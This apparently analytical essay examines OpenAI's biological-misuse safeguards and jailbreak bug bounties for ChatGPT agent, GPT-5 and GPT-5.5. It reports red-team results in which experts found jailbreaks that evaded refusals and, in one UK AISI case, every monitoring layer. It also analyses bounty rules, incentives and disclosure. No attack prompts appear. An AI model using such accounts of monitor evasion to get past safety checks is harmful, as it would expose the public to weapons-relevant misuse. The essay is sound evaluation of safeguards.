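For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the threat model, the content categories and the general system of bans. It also reused ChatGPT agent's classifier and monitor and did not test them again, so the recall figures in the August card are the July results. Skipping new tests was reasonable for the classifier, which only has to recognise biology. It is more doubtful for the monitor, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions" (safe partial answers where an older model might have refused outright), and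 these may be harder for a monitor to sort.

The model's own training had improved. On the hard red-team prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave safe responses 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3 and 87.9% for ChatGPT agent. On the prompts resembling real use, it scored 95.7%, slightly below ChatGPT agent's 96.9%.

The main new safeguards were for the API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI had not previously offered a High biological model through the API, where it can be hard to tell whether a suspicious request comes from a developer or one of their customers. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole product. It can also hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor has checked them, ask developers for identity or payment details,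 and withdraw developers' access.

OpenAI then ran three biological red-team campaigns with a prototype of the monitor available:

- In side-by-side comparisons with o3, red-teamers with PhDs or studying for them judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time (95% interval 53.2% to 66.9%).
- When red-teamers tried to get the fullest possible answers on ten biological scoring guides, the two models gave similar results, with o3 often disclosing slightly more.
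- Nineteen biology PhDs spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks in the API. They reported 46, or roughly one every eight hours, but OpenAI judged that only three contained specific information of practical use. It said the monitor would have blocked all three.

The side-by-side result is a modest improvement. The API campaign comes closer to measuring attackers' effort. By OpenAI's count, each useful report took about 127 hours of expert work.

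Red-teamers on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI decided that the other two were grading errors. That share is much higher than the monitor's recall of 0.838, but the red-teamers may have had little reason to look for a way past the monitor, since OpenAI's wording suggests that it checked these answers against the monitor afterwards.

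FAR.AI and UK AISI looked for ways past the whole system. OpenAI says in the card that FAR.AI, in 80 hours, found several partial vulnerabilities and a "potential" attack on the whole system that produced much poorer answers. FAR.AI was blunter in its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), writing that its team "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI mitigated the problem before release. The two accounts are compatible, since an attack can get past every filter and still yield a poor answer, but someone who read only OpenAI's could easily underestimate how far FAR.AI got.

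UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the output from all but one, which evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the system card on launch day. OpenAI said that anyone developing the attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban. This is a good reason to doubt that a novice would find such a jailbreak alone, but someone who got a finished one from its inventor could skip the trial and error that sets off the flags.

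Later results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that safeguards of this kind can delay attackers considerably. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, but it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Seven hours is also much less than the weeks or months that OpenAI expects an attacker to spend.

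## What the bounties tested and what they add

In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI said it wanted to know whether a reproducible, universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards existed after release, so that it could learn from it and fix it quickly. It acknowledged that people might find new universal jailbreaks once the product was public.

OpenAI still judged this risk to be sufficiently minimised, mainly for three reasons:

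- It expected universal jailbreaks to be hard to find.
- Users who sought dangerous biological content risked a ban.
- It expected the bounty and its rapid remediation process to help it discover and respond to jailbreaks that people did find.

Three weeks later OpenAI repeated this judgement for GPT-5 almost word for word.

The bounty was therefore part of the case for releasing ChatGPT agent, although no researcher had yet tested anything under it. A system for finding and fixing faults can count toward safety before it has found any, but the safety case then relied on a forecast of how well the bounty would work. Checking that forecast would require knowing how many jailbreaks the bounty turned up and how long OpenAI took to fix them.

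### The rules of the 2025 rounds

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set researchers the same basic challenge of writing one prompt that, from a clean chat, got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first to do so and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. It said it might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

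OpenAI invited people from a vetted list and took applications from researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants sent their name, affiliation, a brief summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. The people it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

| | ChatGPT agent round | GPT-5 round |
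|---|---|---|
| Model launched | 17 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Applications | 17 to 29 July | 25 August to 15 September |
| Testing began | 29 July | 16 September |
| Days from launch to testing | 12 | 40 |
| Rule on moderation | None stated | The prompt must not trigger moderation |

Neither round could inform OpenAI's decision to release the model it tested. The ChatGPT agent round could in principle have informed the decision to release GPT-5, because the two products share a classifier and monitor, and testing began nine days before GPT-5 launched. But OpenAI reported nothing from that round when it described how it tested GPT-5's safeguards.

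Because of the delay, the researchers who started in mid-September may have faced better safeguards than ordinary users had in August. OpenAI was still patching the safeguards when GPT-5 launched, and it planned to strengthen them further after release.

### What each condition measures

The ten questions test how broadly a prompt works. A prompt that works on each question 80% of the time would work on all ten in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰) if the outcomes were independent. The outcomes are probably correlated, since a prompt that defeats the safeguards on one question is likely to do well on others, and this would raise the figure. OpenAI didn't state in the published terms how many attempts each researcher could make or how often a winning prompt had to work. These details matter because a persistent attacker can also retry.

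Requiring a single prompt tests whether someone can reuse the method, which is the property OpenAI worries about most. The $10,000 prize was for a weaker result, in which the safeguards fail on every question but the attacker has to adapt the method. For someone prepared to spend months on a plan, several working prompts could be nearly as useful as a single universal one.

OpenAI described the task a little differently in the ChatGPT agent card, as a "ladder" of steps to solve with a single jailbreak strategy. A strategy could include rewriting the prompt for each question, which the terms of the $25,000 prize seem to rule out. So a researcher who found a reliable general technique might have qualified only for the smaller prize.

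Because the chat starts clean, the prompt has to work without earlier messages that prepare the model to cooperate. Starting clean makes the result easier to reproduce and the prompt easier to share, but it excludes attacks that build up over many messages.

OpenAI made the challenge harder for GPT-5 by adding the words "without prompting moderation". Under either set of rules, a researcher fails if a filter blocks the answer. The new wording seems to also exclude prompts that get an answer but are flagged, although OpenAI did not define moderation in the terms. A win in the GPT-5 round would therefore provide some evidence about detection as well as refusals, but it would not show whether a later review of the account would have caught the user.

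Avoiding moderation while developing a jailbreak prompt is probably difficult. In the Gray Swan campaign before GPT-5's release, OpenAI found that the system blocked red-teamers once every four messages on average. An ordinary user blocked that often might be banned before finishing a jailbreak. OpenAI didn't say whether it would suspend bans for bounty participants, so how closely their position resembled a real attacker's is hard to tell.

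The challenge covers only some of the risks that OpenAI listed as remaining after its safeguards. One is that users might collect harmless-looking information across many sessions and combine it, which a clean-chat test doesn't measure. Another is that OpenAI might have drawn the line between safe and dangerous content in the wrong place. Because OpenAI wrote the questions, they are unlikely to expose dangerous topics that it had wrongly classed as safe. A third is that ChatGPT agent might briefly show dangerous material in its visible working before a filter blocked the final answer. It is unclear from the terms whether such a leak would have counted.

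### From a report to a fix

Jailbreaks reach OpenAI's rapid remediation team from the bounty, from monitoring of social media and other outside sites, and from suspicious biological queries in the product's own traffic. OpenAI says that the process patches every universal jailbreak it discovers. For each report, the team may:

1. reproduce the jailbreak, to rule out a lucky answer;
2. confirm that OpenAI's systems missed it;
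3. patch the automated systems;
4. update the content policy and the safety tests;
5. decide whether the model needs retraining.

Changing a filter is presumably quicker than retraining the model, and a patch to the shared filters could protect both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. But a narrow patch could block the submitted prompt while close variants still work. Adding the jailbreak to the safety tests helps with this only if OpenAI also tests variants it did not use to make the patch.

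OpenAI also promised to routinely review all the vulnerabilities it found and how it had dealt with them. It set no public deadline for a fix and did not say that it would restrict a model while a universal jailbreak remained unpatched. A bounty can help OpenAI learn of a jailbreak sooner, but someone else may already be using it, and the time from report to patch depends on OpenAI.

### What a win or an unclaimed prize would show

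A win would show that one prompt could defeat the safeguards on all ten questions in the version then running. OpenAI never claimed that no universal jailbreak existed, though a win would contradict such a claim. A win would not show that the answers were good enough to help someone build a weapon. OpenAI decides what counts as a successful answer and has not published the marking scheme. The standard matters a great deal, because before GPT-5's release OpenAI judged that only three of 46 reported jailbreaks contained information of practical use.

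How long a winner took also matters, because OpenAI predicted that universal jailbreaks would be hard to find. A win on the first afternoon would be strong evidence against that prediction, while a win after two months of full-time work by a specialist might even support it.

It is harder to draw a conclusion if nobody wins. Suppose that 50 researchers work independently and each has the same chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰:

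| Each researcher's chance of success | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | about 8% |
| 1% | about 61% |

If 50 researchers tried and failed, an unclaimed prize would be surprising if each had a 5% chance of success but ordinary if each had a 1% chance. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now give the 1% case a probability of about 89%. But even a 1% chance would be worrying for a product with a very large number of users, because one person who succeeds can share the prompt. It would take about 300 independent failures for a 1% chance to begin to look implausible by the usual statistical standard.

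Researchers' attempts are also unlikely to be fully independent, because many will know the same published techniques and try them first. If 50 people provide only as much variety as ten independent ones, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that nobody succeeds rises to about 60%. That is almost as high as in the more reassuring case, so a bounty with no successes would barely help distinguish the two cases.

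How much effort researchers put in is also unknown. Only the first universal jailbreak earns the $25,000, so with 50 equally skilled researchers, each can expect about $460 on average in the 5% case and about $200 in the 1% case. That pays for a few hours of expert work at most. Some people will spend far longer because they enjoy the problem or care about the risk, but the money alone gives them little reason to spend the weeks or months that OpenAI expects an attacker to spend.

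### Confidentiality and the missing results

The Preparedness Framework refers to "public jailbreak bounties", and OpenAI called the ChatGPT agent bounty "public" in the same sentence that limited it to selected researchers. Only the call for applications was public. OpenAI wrote the questions, chose who could attempt them, judged the answers and controlled what anyone could disclose.

There are good security reasons for much of this. Publishing a working universal jailbreak before OpenAI had fixed it would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. The answers could contain dangerous biological information, and the questions might reveal which steps OpenAI considers most important to block. OpenAI gave no reason for the confidentiality in the bounty terms, but it says in both system cards that it leaves out details attackers could use. Vetting follows from the same concern, because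 an open contest would offer strangers money to extract hazardous information.

Vetting also reduces the number and variety of people who attempt the bounties, and a talented person with no track record may not get in. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, so that person would have no obvious way to be paid for finding a biological one.

OpenAI could publish the number of researchers, the hours they worked, whether anyone won and how long the fix took without revealing a prompt, so the security argument doesn't apply to such a summary. It might reasonably wait until it had patched the problem, since attackers who heard of a win would know there was a flaw to find.

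OpenAI has released comparable information about other tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It also discloses that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final fixes worked. Similar details about the biological bounty would make it informative to outsiders while giving an attacker very little.

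OpenAI does not appear to have published a result, a payout or a patch time for the 2025 rounds. The GPT-5.5 card, released nine months after the first round began, includes a section on the biological bounty. *GPT 5.5*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a sentence about the programme from the card. The sentence is identical to one OpenAI used in July 2025, and it describes who can take part but gives no outcome.

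The non-disclosure agreement covers findings, so a successful researcher might not be free to announce one, and this silence is not evidence that nobody won. Outsiders can't apply the 50-researcher calculation to either round, because they don't know how many people took part or whether they all failed. OpenAI and the SAG presumably know both, so they may have learned much more from the bounties than anyone else has.

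### The 2026 rounds

OpenAI narrowed the challenge for GPT-5.5, which it released on 23 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), researchers had to get the model to answer five questions with one prompt, again from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The top prize was still $25,000, but OpenAI no longer listed the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. Applications opened on launch day and closed on 22 June.

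The new challenge was easier if the questions were as hard as before. A prompt that works on each question 80% of the time would answer all five in about 33% of attempts, about three times as often as it would answer all ten. But OpenAI may have chosen harder questions, and its reasons for the change are not public. Without the $10,000 prize, researchers also had less incentive to report a set of prompts that worked together, although OpenAI could still pay for partial success.

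The round covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool, so a universal jailbreak found in ordinary ChatGPT would not have qualified. OpenAI also called the questions "bio safety" questions, whereas in 2025 it had called them "bio/chem". The High designation still covers chemistry, so this round may not have tested the chemistry safeguards.

Before the release, OpenAI had found that persistent experts could get the model itself to produce dangerous biological answers. It said that a separate classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks and that the final system blocked every serious jailbreak OpenAI had verified. It didn't say how many attempts or hours these biological tests involved. The bounty gave other researchers a chance to find a method the classifier would miss.

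On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into a standing programme, which it called "private". It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and offered it for both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 in scope. New researchers could apply at any time, and applicants from the GPT-5.5 round did not have to reapply.

The standing programme fixes much of the timing problem. OpenAI published GPT-5.6's system card on the same day, so researchers already in the programme could apparently start almost at once instead of waiting 12 or 40 days. OpenAI can act on their results sooner, and a continuing programme should give it a better record for assessing the next model.

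The higher reward is hard to interpret. OpenAI might have doubled it because nobody had succeeded, because someone had, or because it wanted experts to spend more time on the problem. In November OpenAI also increased the rewards in its separate programme for software vulnerabilities. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical flaw can earn a base payment of up to $100,000, twice the biological reward. That price may partly reflect how much other buyers would pay for software flaws, so it doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI considers them twice as serious.

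OpenAI does not seem to have announced a further change to the biological programme. In late October it still named GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope after July, even though it had released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI tells participating researchers directly about scope changes, so it may have added Astra without announcing it publicly.
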